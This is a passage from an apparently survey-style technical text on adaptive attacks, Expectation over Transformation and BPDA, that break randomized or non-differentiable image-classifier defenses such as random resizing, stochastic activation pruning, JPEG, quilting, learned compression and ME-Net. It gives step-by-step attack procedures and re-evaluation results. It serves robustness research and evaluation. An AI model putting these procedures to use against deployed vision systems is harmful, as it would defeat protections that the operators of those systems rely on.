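F(x) = Σ pᵢ · L(f(tᵢ(x)))

∇F(x) = Σ pᵢ · ∇L(f(tᵢ(x))) = E_{t∼T}[∇L(f(t(x)))]

The gradient of the average is therefore the average of the gradients. An attacker can estimate it by sampling several transformations, backpropagating through each, and averaging the resulting gradients.

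The derivation assumes that the loss has a derivative at x for nearly every draw and that the probabilities don't depend on x. If a transformation includes rounding, the attacker has to add a BPDA surrogate. If the probabilities depend on x, the product rule adds the term Σ ∇pᵢ(x) · L(f(tᵢ(x))), which the average of the sampled gradients leaves out. For a continuous distribution, the sum becomes an integral, which can be exchanged with the derivative if the gradients near x never exceed a bound that may vary with the draw but has a finite average.

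The attack is PGD with an extra loop:

1. Start from the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Draw k new transformations from the defense's distribution.
3. Apply each one to the current image, run the classifier, and backpropagate the loss through both the classifier and the transformation to the pixels.
4. Average the k gradients.
5. Take one PGD step with the average and project the result back into the budget.
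6. Return to step 2 and draw again.
7. Test the finished image on further draws that played no part in the attack.

Each step takes k times as much computation as an ordinary PGD step. The k runs are independent, so a graphics processor can do many of them at once.

### Why one draw can mislead

Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel is +3 in a quarter of the draws and −0.5 in the rest. The mean is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 0.5 = +0.375, so the attacker should increase the pixel's value. However, a single draw gives a negative derivative 75% of the time.

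The average of k draws is positive if more than one draw in seven is a +3. The binomial distribution gives the probability that the average is not positive, and this probability determines how far the pixel moves on average over 100 steps of equal size, if we ignore the budget.

| Draws per step | Chance of the wrong sign | Average net movement over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50 steps the wrong way |
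| 3 | 42% | 16 steps the right way |
| 10 | 24% | 51 steps the right way |
| 30 | 10% | 80 steps the right way |
| 100 | under 1% | 99 steps the right way |

Running the one-draw attack for longer makes its result worse. A thousand steps with one draw each take as much computation as a hundred steps with ten draws each, but the one-draw steps push the pixel steadily to the wrong edge of the perturbation budget.

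The sign function causes this. If each step were proportional to the gradient, even one draw per step would move the pixel the right way on average, because each +3 outweighs several draws of −0.5. The example is also deliberately lopsided. If the derivatives were spread symmetrically around a positive mean, a single draw would have the right sign more often than not, and many steps with one draw each could replace a few steps that each average many draws. The number of draws an attacker needs therefore depends on how the gradients vary from run to run.

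### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defense that needs no retraining. The classifier's original input is 299 pixels on each side. The defense resizes the picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 pixels. A picture of size r has (331 − r + 1)² possible positions, from 1,089 for the smallest size to 4 for the largest, so there are 12,528 patterns across all sizes. On ImageNet pictures that four networks had all classified correctly, accuracy with the defense was between 97.3% and 99.3%.

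They reasoned that iterative attacks fit a perturbation closely to one network and one alignment of pixels, so a small shift should destroy it, and an attacker can't know which shift is coming. They acknowledged that the strongest attack would take every pattern into account, but called this "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge.

They therefore tested three weaker attackers. One ignored the defense, one assumed that the picture always sat in the center at its original size, and one used 21 fixed patterns. These patterns placed the picture at five sizes in the four corners and the center of the frame, except that the largest size fills the frame and has only one position. The table gives the accuracy of a defended Inception-v3 network on new random patterns. DeepFool and C&W (the Carlini–Wagner attack) search iteratively for the smallest change that causes an error.

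| Attack | Made without the defense | Made on one pattern | Made on 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 10 brightness levels | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The C&W examples reduced accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns the attacker used, but accuracy was 62.9% on new patterns because the examples had overfit to the original 21. With so few patterns, the optimizer can find a perturbation that exploits details of each one, and those details disappear when the picture moves. Searching for the smallest possible change probably made the overfitting worse, since such a search tends to stop just past the point where the label changes, and a slight disturbance can change the label back.

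Two results in the table suggest that the defense was weaker than it seemed. Going from one pattern to 21 cut accuracy against C&W by about 34 percentage points, so more patterns might well have cut it further. The one-step attack, the crudest, also did best, which is one of the usual warning signs, although the comparison is not quite fair because that attack always used its full allowance.

EOT replaces the fixed list with new random draws at every step, which keeps the perturbation from overfitting to a few patterns. The attacker never needs to compute all 12,528. The error of a sampled average depends on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker draws, but hardly at all on how many patterns exist, just as a poll of a large country needs about as many respondents as a poll of a small one. The derivation's assumptions also hold here. For any given draw, each output pixel is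 a copy of an input pixel, a weighted average of input pixels, or a border pixel, so the transformation has the form Mx + b, like the rendering of the turtle, and the probabilities of the sizes and positions do not depend on the picture.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran this attack on Inception-v3 with a budget of 0.031. EOT lowered accuracy to 0.0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. The best attack in the original evaluation had left accuracy at 32.8% with a somewhat larger budget of 10 brightness levels, or about 0.039. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an image as broken only if the classifier misclassified it in all ten runs. A perturbation that worked on 90% of patterns would pass that test only 35% of the time, and one that worked on 99% would pass it 90% of the time. Complete success on 1,000 images therefore means that nearly every perturbation worked on nearly every pattern.

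The strict rule also covers defenders who run the classifier many times and take a vote, because the vote will be wrong if almost every run is wrong.

Xie and colleagues showed that a perturbation fitted to some padding positions usually fails on another, even one pixel away. In one experiment, they allowed only one pixel of padding, which leaves four positions, and made C&W examples on three of them. Accuracy was 0.8% on those three and 70.2% on the fourth. But they didn't test whether a different perturbation, equally small, would work on all four. The security of a random defense depends on whether such a perturbation exists, and an attack that never searches for one can't determine that.

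The defense had placed second in the defense track of a public contest, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Xie's team combined it with an adversarially trained network and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. Their entry scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone. Every defense in the contest faced the same attacks, so the ranking measures resistance to attacks that nobody had designed for this defense. The EOT result covers random resizing on an ordinary network, not this combination.

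### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) puts the randomness inside the classifier, rather than before it as random resizing does. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) introduced SAP in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. They took the idea from game theory, where a player often does best by choosing at random when an opponent can anticipate any fixed move.

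Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the activations that a layer outputs. SAP gives each one a probability proportional to its size,

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ |hₖ|

and draws r times from this distribution, with replacement. It sets every activation that no draw selected to zero. It divides each survivor by its chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r, so that the average value of each activation stays the same. With r = 10, an activation with p = 0.1 survives 65% of the time, and SAP then multiplies it by about 1.5. An activation with p = 0.001 survives 1% of the time, and SAP multiplies it by about 100.

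Dhillon and his co-authors correctly wrote that an adversary who knows about SAP should follow the sign of the average gradient and can estimate that average by sampling, which is the same method as EOT. They used 100 samples for one-step attacks and 10 samples per step for an iterative attack, although Athalye, Carlini and Wagner state that Dhillon's group evaluated SAP only with single-step attacks.

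The iterative results on CIFAR-10 look odd. The budget here is in brightness levels out of 255.

| Budget | Plain network under attack | SAP, attack made on SAP | SAP, attack made on the plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

An attacker who ignored SAP did much better than one who had full access to it, which is the black-box warning sign again. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the pattern and attributed it to iterative attacks on SAP being noisier and needing much more computation. They found that one backward pass for 512 pictures took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so 100 samples took about 0.6 hours and 1,000 took about 6 hours.

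Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found another problem in the gradient, unrelated to sampling. A weak activation has a survival chance close to zero, and SAP divides by that chance. The derivative of 1/D is −1/D², so a survival chance of 0.01 puts a factor of 10,000 into the backward pass, and smaller chances produce numbers large enough to ruin the calculation. Averaging cannot fix this, because a single exploded gradient out of ten dominates the average.

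Once they had fixed the numerical fault, ten samples per step were enough. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. At the larger budget, it was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the network erred in all ten runs. A budget of 0.015 is close to the four brightness levels at which Dhillon's group had measured 76.7%, also with ten samples per step. The figures are not strictly comparable because the two groups attacked different networks. Dhillon's group also moved one brightness level at a time and stopped after four steps, whereas Athalye and his co-authors ran at least 100 steps in all of their attacks.

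The numerical fault may also explain why only SAP worked in the original paper, a question Dhillon's group left open. The group tried several other kinds of randomness, including noise on the weights, noise on the activations and random deletion of weights, but none made the network noticeably more robust. Although random deletion of weights uses the same rescaling formula as SAP, the weights do not depend on the picture, so backpropagation to the pixels does not differentiate the division. In SAP, the survival chances depend on the activations and therefore on the picture. If the original code differentiated through them, only SAP would have had the exploding gradients.

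That dependence also violates an assumption of EOT. Because the picture affects which activations survive, the averaged gradient lacks the product-rule term and is slightly wrong even with unlimited samples. The attack still succeeded, much as BPDA succeeds with an approximate derivative.

SAP can fail to hinder even an attacker who doesn't average gradients. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied SAP at a single point in a CIFAR-10 network and ran plain PGD at several strengths. On average, 29.4% of attacks failed, compared with 29.2% on the undefended network. The gradients varied very little from run to run, so a single draw was a good estimate. This result doesn't transfer directly to SAP's original form, which acts on every layer. Defenses with more variable gradients withstood plain PGD better in the same experiment.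 That would be expected if PGD was following bad gradient estimates, and it doesn't show how well those defenses would withstand an attack that averages gradients.

### The argument from attack cost

Xie's group considered the full attack impossible to compute, and Dhillon's group pointed to the hours an attack takes. The effort an attack requires does not show that no adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner rejected effort as a measure of robustness in 2018, but the argument has returned in defenses for vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process each patch as a token.

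Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, defend vision transformers that save computation by discarding unimportant tokens. An attacker can perturb a picture so that such a network keeps nearly all its tokens and does more computation, though the label may stay the same. MOAT resizes the picture by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, and applies JPEG compression. On DeiT-Small, MOAT cut the share of the computational savings lost to the attack from 60.6% to 7.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures from 83.5% to 76.5%.

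Goyal and colleagues argue that random resizing would force adaptive attackers to use EOT, which takes more computation and time, and that the rounding in JPEG would obstruct the attackers' gradients, but they report no adaptive attack. Only the resizing is random, and a BPDA surrogate can stand in for the rounding.

Averaging over ten random draws per step would require roughly ten times as much computation. The attack on the undefended model takes 500 steps. One forward pass through DeiT-Small without discarding tokens takes 4.54 billion operations, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as many, so the attack needs about 7 trillion operations per picture. With ten draws per step, it needs about 70 trillion. On a graphics processor that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, the attack would take about seven seconds instead of less than one.

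The argument about added computation has some force here, because this attack aims to waste the victim's computation. The perturbed picture makes the victim perform about 0.86 billion extra operations each time it is submitted. To waste more computation than the attack consumes, an attacker must already submit the same picture about 8,000 times, and ten draws per step raise that to about 80,000. That might deter someone who only wants to run up the victim's computing bill, but not someone who wants to slow down a particular system at a particular moment. The argument doesn't apply to attacks that aim for a wrong label, where one success may be enough.

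In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) go further and claim that randomness makes EOT ineffective. They defend against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed stickers that make a classifier ignore the rest of the scene. STRAP-ViT compares the numbers in each token with those typical of clean pictures and picks out the tokens that differ most. It then alters these tokens with a random selection from three operations, in random order. One limits extreme values, one shrinks and shifts the token, and one converts it into positive numbers that add up to 1. With a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, the defense raised accuracy on ImageNet from 3.6% to 78.8%, close to the 80.5% on clean pictures.

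Three operations allow only 15 ordered selections for each token, far fewer than Xie's 12,528 patterns. If several tokens change independently, the combinations multiply, and the operations' parameters can also vary. But a large number of combinations alone does not prevent the attack, because an attacker can sample them instead of trying them all.

Unlike Goyal's group, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. They trained a patch to look statistically normal and keep working after all three operations, and it lowered accuracy by no more than 15% from the clean level. This is better evidence than an argument about how much computation an attack would take, but they give neither the number of draws per step nor the number of steps. The attack may also have been harder than necessary, because a patch can succeed by either escaping detection or surviving the operations. Requiring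 both ruled out patches that would have succeeded in only one of these ways.

Randomness could in principle prevent an attack if every perturbation within the budget failed on a large share of the draws. Averaging the gradient would then not produce a perturbation that works reliably. Even so, an attacker who could submit the same picture repeatedly might succeed, since a perturbation that works on 30% of draws has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

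STRAP-ViT may also work for a reason unrelated to its randomness. Its designers say that the operations eliminate the information in the tokens, which would prevent a patch from influencing the classifier through them. If so, a fixed sequence of the same operations should protect the network about as well as a random one. An evaluator could check this by fixing the sequence and attacking again with exact gradients.

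## JPEG compression, quilting and cropping: both tools together

A defense can transform its input in a way that is both random and non-differentiable, and an attacker then needs both EOT and BPDA. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of processing an image before an ImageNet classifier receives it. Cropping is random, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are non-differentiable, and total variation minimization and image quilting are both random and non-differentiable.

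### The five transformations

Cropping and rescaling cuts 30 random 90-by-90-pixel squares out of a 224-by-224 image, enlarges each to full size, and averages the classifier's 30 predictions. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100 discards fine detail.

Total variation minimization throws away a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the picture from the rest. If x is the input and m is a mask with a 1 for each value kept and a 0 for each value dropped, the rebuilt picture z is the solution of

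minimize ‖m ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + 0.03 · TV(z)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring rows and columns. The first term keeps z close to the surviving pixels and the second keeps it smooth. Faint speckle adds a lot of total variation, so the second term tends to remove it.

Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a database of a million clean 5-by-5 patches, so no pixel that the attacker changed reaches the classifier. For each position, the algorithm finds the ten stored patches most similar to the input, picks one at random, and joins overlapping patches along the least visible seam.

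Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and random. They dismissed the median filter because an attacker can backpropagate through it, and they expected quilting and total variation minimization to be the strongest of the five transformations. They wrote that a non-differentiable, random transformation would hinder even an attacker who knew it, but the attackers in their experiments knew at most the network and its weights, not the transformation.

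This makes one of their comparisons uneven. Against the DeepFool attack, a combination of cropping, total variation minimization and quilting kept 51.5% accuracy, while a network with ensemble adversarial training kept 1.8%. The attacker had full knowledge of the adversarially trained network but not of the transformations, and Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this favored the transformations.

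Their results also contain two of the usual warning signs. With total variation minimization, the one-step attack cut accuracy to 31.4%, while its iterative version cut it only to 41.0% and C&W only to 48.4%. With quilting on a classifier that had not been retrained, accuracy hardly fell as the perturbation grew. Quilting also did not always owe its success to randomness. In the experiment where it stopped 80–90% of attacks made on a different network, the algorithm always chose the single nearest patch.

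### The combined attack

Athalye and colleagues matched the attack to each transformation.

| Transformation | Random | Non-differentiable | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Yes | No | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | No | Yes | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | No | Yes | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variation minimization | Yes | Yes | EOT and BPDA |
| Image quilting | Yes | Yes | EOT and BPDA |

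A crop, like the random resizing above, has an exact gradient for each draw. For the last two transformations, the attacker puts BPDA inside the EOT loop. Let t(x, r) be the transformed picture when the random values are r:

1. Draw k sets of random values, r₁ to r_k.
2. Run the real transformation on the current image with each set, which gives k pictures uᵢ = t(x, rᵢ).
3. Run the classifier on each uᵢ and backpropagate the loss to uᵢ.
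4. Pass each gradient back to x through the surrogate. With the identity, this leaves the gradient unchanged.
5. Average the k gradients and take one step.
6. Return to step 1 with new draws, and test the finished image on the real defense with draws that the attack never used.

With the identity as the surrogate, the gradient estimate is

(1/k) · Σ ∇ᵤL(f(u)) at u = t(x, rᵢ)

If a random transformation moves pixels, the surrogate must account for the same random draw used in the forward pass. For a random crop followed by JPEG, the attacker should replace only JPEG with the identity in the backward pass and differentiate the crop exactly. Otherwise the gradient for one part of the image would be applied to another. Averaging over more draws reduces noise in the gradient estimate, but it doesn't correct the error from the surrogate.

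Athalye and colleagues do not name the surrogate they used for quilting and total variation minimization, but the identity is the natural choice because both defenses produce a picture that resembles the input. The attack works on quilting even though the classifier receives only clean patches, because the attacker can still influence which patches the algorithm selects, and the classifier can misclassify an arrangement of clean patches.

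Guo and colleagues found that their strongest defenses kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest perturbation they considered. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result on Inception-v3, then reduced accuracy to 0% with a targeted success rate of 100%. They attacked each transformation separately, reasoning that a combination of defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

Athalye and colleagues report the size of that perturbation as 0.005 in their table but 0.05 in their text, and the figure in the text is probably a misprint. Both figures are root-mean-square changes, meaning the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. Guo and colleagues instead used normalized dissimilarity, ‖x − x′‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, averaged over the images, and its value here is 0.01. For each picture, this equals the root-mean-square change divided by the root-mean-square brightness.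 That brightness can't exceed 1, so a normalized dissimilarity of 0.01 rules out a change of 0.05. A change of 0.005 fits a picture with a brightness of 0.5. If 0.005 is correct, the typical pixel value changed by little more than one brightness level out of 255.

Such small changes can survive even rounding to eight levels. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 7% of them lie within 0.005 of a rounding boundary, and any value pushed across one jumps by about 0.143, almost 30 times the attacker's change.

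### How JPEG works

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, rebuilt JPEG from operations that an attacker can differentiate. The encoder has five steps that matter here:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two color channels.
2. Average the color channels over squares of 2 by 2 pixels, since people see less detail in color than in brightness.
3. Split each channel into blocks of 8 by 8.
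4. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely checkered. Each pattern has a coefficient c, which gives its strength.
5. Divide each coefficient by a step size Q and round to the nearest integer.

The decoder multiplies by Q and reverses the other steps, so a coefficient c becomes Q · round(c/Q). In the brightness channel at quality 75, Q is 8 for the flat pattern and 49.5 for the finest one. The finest pattern disappears unless its coefficient is at least about 25 in magnitude.

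JPEG compression removes some perturbations but preserves others. An attacker who changes each pixel by one brightness level can shift the finest coefficient by at most 6.6, which is usually too little to survive compression. Making the whole block one level brighter shifts the flat coefficient by 8, exactly one quantization step, so JPEG preserves that change.

Every step of JPEG except the rounding is linear, apart from constants, so only the rounding destroys the derivative. Suppose the attacker uses the identity for the rounding alone and differentiates the rest. The encoder divides each coefficient by Q and the decoder multiplies it by Q, so the derivative for a coefficient is (1/Q) · 1 · Q = 1. The decoder's other steps undo the encoder's, which leaves the identity for brightness and a 2-by-2 average for color. This explains why Athalye and colleagues could replace all of JPEG with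 the identity on the backward pass and lose little.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses the identity only for the rounding. Its goal is to protect personal photographs with changes that survive compression and keep deepfake software from learning a face. The paper presents this use of the straight-through estimator as new, but the 2018 attack had already used nearly the same surrogate. It also claims that the method lets the optimizer find the frequencies that survive compression. That information can only come from the forward pass, where the real rounding removes weak patterns, because Q cancels on the backward pass.

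### Smooth JPEG compared with the identity

Shin and Song replaced the rounding with a smooth version. For v = c/Q, they used

r(v) = round(v) + (v − round(v))³

whose derivative is 3(v − round(v))². The derivative is 0 when v is an integer and rises to 0.75 halfway between two integers. For the finest pattern at quality 75, a coefficient of 2 has a derivative of about 0.005 and a coefficient of 20 has one of about 0.49. The identity gives 1 in both cases. The smooth version therefore directs the attack toward coefficients that are close to rounding differently, and away from details that JPEG will erase anyway.

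They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy under a ten-step iterative attack with a budget of one brightness level.

| Gradient computed through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Classifier alone | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| Smooth JPEG at quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
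| All four settings together | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

An attack computed for one quality setting overfits to it, just as attacks on a few padding patterns did. Combining the four settings works much like EOT, except that Shin and Song gave more weight to the settings with the lowest loss. With a budget of seven brightness levels, the combined attack raised the targeted success rate at quality 25 from 0.1% to 69.1%.

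They used the smooth JPEG on both passes while searching and real JPEG only to test the result. Replacing both passes had failed against PixelDefend and worked poorly against thermometer encoding, but here the smooth function stays within an eighth of a step of the real rounding. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) uses the same function on both passes for JPEG and for reduced color precision.

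*Keep It Real*, by Samuel Räber and colleagues, compares the smooth JPEG with the identity as surrogates. On a ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, ten steps cut accuracy from 70.3% to 8.7% with the smooth version and to 18.7% with the identity. After 400 steps with the smooth version, accuracy fell to 0.3%. The better surrogate therefore mainly saves steps, which is consistent with Athalye and colleagues reaching 0% using the identity and at least 100 steps.

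Combining JPEG with other measures can make targeted attacks harder. *The Efficacy of Shield under Different Threat Models* (2019) re-tests Shield, which adds randomness and an ensemble of networks to JPEG compression. Targeted PGD with full knowledge of the defense succeeded 64.3% of the time when the ensemble's networks had been retrained and 48.9% when they had been trained from scratch. The retrained networks were more alike, so one perturbation could more easily fool them all. These figures don't measure how often an untargeted attack would succeed.

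### Pixel deflection and the guided denoiser

Two defenses from CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference, also clean a picture before classification. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. The high-level representation guided denoiser is a neural network trained to remove the perturbation. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked both on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255, which is stricter than in the original papers.

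They used BPDA for the pixel replacement and reduced accuracy to 0%. Targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time, counting an attack as successful if the classifier output the chosen label in nine of ten runs. They do not mention averaging gradients over random draws. If few pixels move on each run, the gradient may vary too little to need averaging.

Breaking the guided denoiser required neither technique, because it is differentiable and has no randomness. Ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0% and achieved 100% targeted success. The denoiser's creators had reported good results because they attacked the classifier without the denoiser.

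### Learned compression

Recent work replaces JPEG with neural networks. An encoder turns the picture into a compact code and a decoder reconstructs it. Engineers train such a pair to minimize

rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

The rate is the number of bits in the code. Distortion measures how far each reconstruction is from its original, and realism measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural pictures. When the code doesn't preserve the exact texture of leaves, a decoder trained only for low distortion tends to blur them, while one trained for realism generates plausible leaves.

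*Keep It Real* tests whether realism makes compression a better defense. Its experiments include Hyperprior, a compressor trained for low distortion, its more realistic relative HiFiC, and CRDR, which has an adjustable realism setting. Räber's group attacked them with exact gradients and with two backward surrogates, the identity and a U-Net, an image-to-image network that they trained to imitate each compressor. This is accuracy on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255:

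| Compressor | No attack | Exact gradient | Identity | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior is the case of gradient masking mentioned earlier. Replacing its exact gradient with random noise made no difference to the attack, but attacks using either surrogate broke Hyperprior. Against the other three compressors, the exact gradient worked best. The identity probably works badly against them because the decoder generates part of each picture itself, so an output pixel no longer changes with the matching input pixel.

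The U-Net attack took 100 steps and the others only ten, so the columns are not directly comparable. For CRDR, Räber's group also ran the exact-gradient attack for longer, on 5,000 pictures:

| Steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Nearly half of the apparent robustness at high realism came from stopping the attack after ten steps. The gap between the two realism settings remains, but part of it comes from the low-realism version's poor accuracy on unattacked pictures. The number of steps may also explain why, at 16/255, the U-Net attack left 8.0% accuracy and the exact gradient left 13.9%. When the exact gradient also had 100 steps, it left only 2.5%. Räber's group suggests instead that large perturbations increase gradient masking.

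They argue that the gap remains because a perturbation has to survive the encoder and still mislead the classifier after the decoder has added new detail. Successful perturbations against CRDR mostly followed the edges of objects. Realistic reconstructions also stay close to the classifier's training images, whereas compression artifacts can themselves cause errors.

There was no sign that realism increases gradient masking. The loss surface around an image was about equally jagged at low and high realism, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32. But the standard deviation was only 0.05 for the classifier alone, so some masking could affect both settings.

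A test with repeated compression supports the same conclusion. Against a defense that applied JPEG 50 times, an attack computed through all 50 rounds left 67.9% accuracy at 8/255. An attack computed through a single round left 7.1%, so the extra rounds had only damaged the gradient. When Räber's group applied CRDR repeatedly, attacks computed through fewer rounds also did better, and the group concluded that standard PGD does not fully overcome CRDR's masking.

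Adding CRDR to eleven of the strongest adversarially trained ImageNet models lowered accuracy under attack in every case, for instance from 65.1% to 60.2% at a perturbation size of 4/255.

Räber's group interprets the results as partial robustness that comes from realism. They also describe realism as an obstacle for future attacks to overcome, and as a promising step toward real robustness if those attacks keep failing. They didn't test compressors based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic pictures, because attacking them takes too much computation. The 19.2% is an upper estimate from an attack with known weaknesses. Running the same attack for longer would probably lower it only slightly, since the last 200 steps lowered it by less than one percentage point, but a better gradient might lower it much further.

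## ME-Net and the re-evaluation of thirteen defenses in 2020

Guo and colleagues published their transformations before BPDA existed, but later defenders could test their own work with BPDA and EOT before publishing it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defenses tested with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen recent defenses from ICLR and two other leading conferences. Most had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but they found a stronger attack on every one.

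### How ME-Net rebuilds a picture

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deletes random pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. Deletion should break up a perturbation, which depends on many small changes working together, while preserving the picture's overall content. ME-Net fills the gaps by treating the picture as a matrix and assuming it has low rank, whereas total variation minimization, a similar method, makes neighboring pixels alike.

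In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same basic row. If one row is (0.1, 0.2) and the next is (0.3, ?), the missing value must be 0.6. In a matrix of rank 5, every row is a mixture of five basic rows, and enough surviving values can still determine the missing ones. Real pictures come close to having low rank. For most CIFAR-10 pictures, fewer than five basic patterns account for 90% of the matrix's energy, the sum of its squared entries.

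If X is the masked picture, the rebuilt picture M is the solution of

minimize ‖M‖_* with Mᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢⱼ for every pixel that the mask kept

The nuclear norm ‖M‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one pattern, so minimizing the norm favors pictures made of few patterns. A faster method, universal singular value thresholding (USVT), splits the masked picture into its patterns and discards the weak ones. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on ten reconstructions of each picture, made from ten different masks, and drew one new mask at test time.

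The reconstruction has no usable derivative, so they attacked it using BPDA with the identity function as the surrogate. The attack ran for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. They also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One reconstructs the image first and computes the perturbation on the reconstruction, and the other restricts the gradient to the image's strongest patterns.

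| Attack, 1,000 steps | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| BPDA on the rebuilt picture | 41.5% | 62.5% |
| BPDA restricted to the strongest patterns | 64.9% | 74.7% |

Total variation minimization kept only 0.4% accuracy against BPDA, and adversarial training alone kept 45.0% on the same kind of network. Yang and colleagues concluded that ME-Net was the first preprocessing defense to remain effective against the strongest BPDA attack. However, an attack designed for one defense should do better than a general one, and both custom attacks did worse, which suggests that they missed ME-Net's weak point.

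### Adding EOT to the attack

The original BPDA attack did not average the gradient over random masks. Yang's group had restarted the attack from several random points, but restarting doesn't make each step more accurate. The group had also tried two attacks that need no gradient, and ME-Net kept 87.4% and 93.0% accuracy against them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that both attacks generally do badly against randomized defenses.

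They obtained two USVT models from Yang's group, one of them adversarially trained. They first repeated the original attack with 200 steps, then averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step.

| Attack | USVT | USVT with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA for the whole defense, no averaging | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA for the whole defense, 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |

Next, they tried to improve the surrogate by using BPDA only for the matrix estimation, since the deletion step multiplies each pixel by 0 or 1 for any given mask and so has an exact derivative. They expected the more precise gradient to strengthen the attack, but it did slightly worse than 15%. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that the exact derivative is zero for every pixel deleted in a draw, while the identity gives a value for every pixel on every draw.

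The identity was also a worse match for ME-Net's preprocessing than anyone had assumed, because on CIFAR-10 USVT hardly restores the image and its output looks much like the masked input. BPDA still worked, as it had with the crude ramps used for thermometer encoding.

To find out why accuracy stopped falling at 15%, Tramèr's group removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone. They couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%, although it hadn't been trained on adversarial examples. Training on masked images had apparently made the classifier somewhat robust, as Yang's group had hoped. Masking at test time had produced most of the apparent robustness but added little actual robustness.

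The adversarially trained ME-Net model fell to 32% accuracy, while the same architecture keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. Yang's group had generated the training examples with BPDA and a new mask at every step. Tramèr and colleagues think this attack was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one, which is also how adversarial training failed for thermometer encoding.

They then trained a model with the slower nuclear-norm method, and the same attack reduced its accuracy to 13%. Each reconstruction takes about a second, so an attack with 200 steps and 40 masks per step would take more than two hours for one picture. They did not test an adversarially trained version because training it would take about ten years of processor time. Yang's group reported 52.8% for that version, but the result for the adversarially trained USVT model gives good reason to doubt that figure.

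### BPDA and EOT in the wrong place

Mixup Inference, a defense by Pang and colleagues (2020), blends the input with other pictures before classifying it. If z gives the classifier's scores before softmax and s₁ to s_K are randomly chosen pictures, the defended classifier outputs

(1/K) · Σ z(0.6x + 0.4sₖ)

with K = 15 in the version that Tramèr's group tested. Pang's group had tried to account for the randomness by running PGD several times and averaging the finished adversarial examples. EOT would have averaged the gradients before each step instead. If one run raises a pixel and another lowers it, the average of the finished examples leaves the pixel where it started, and the result may fool the classifier on none of the blends.

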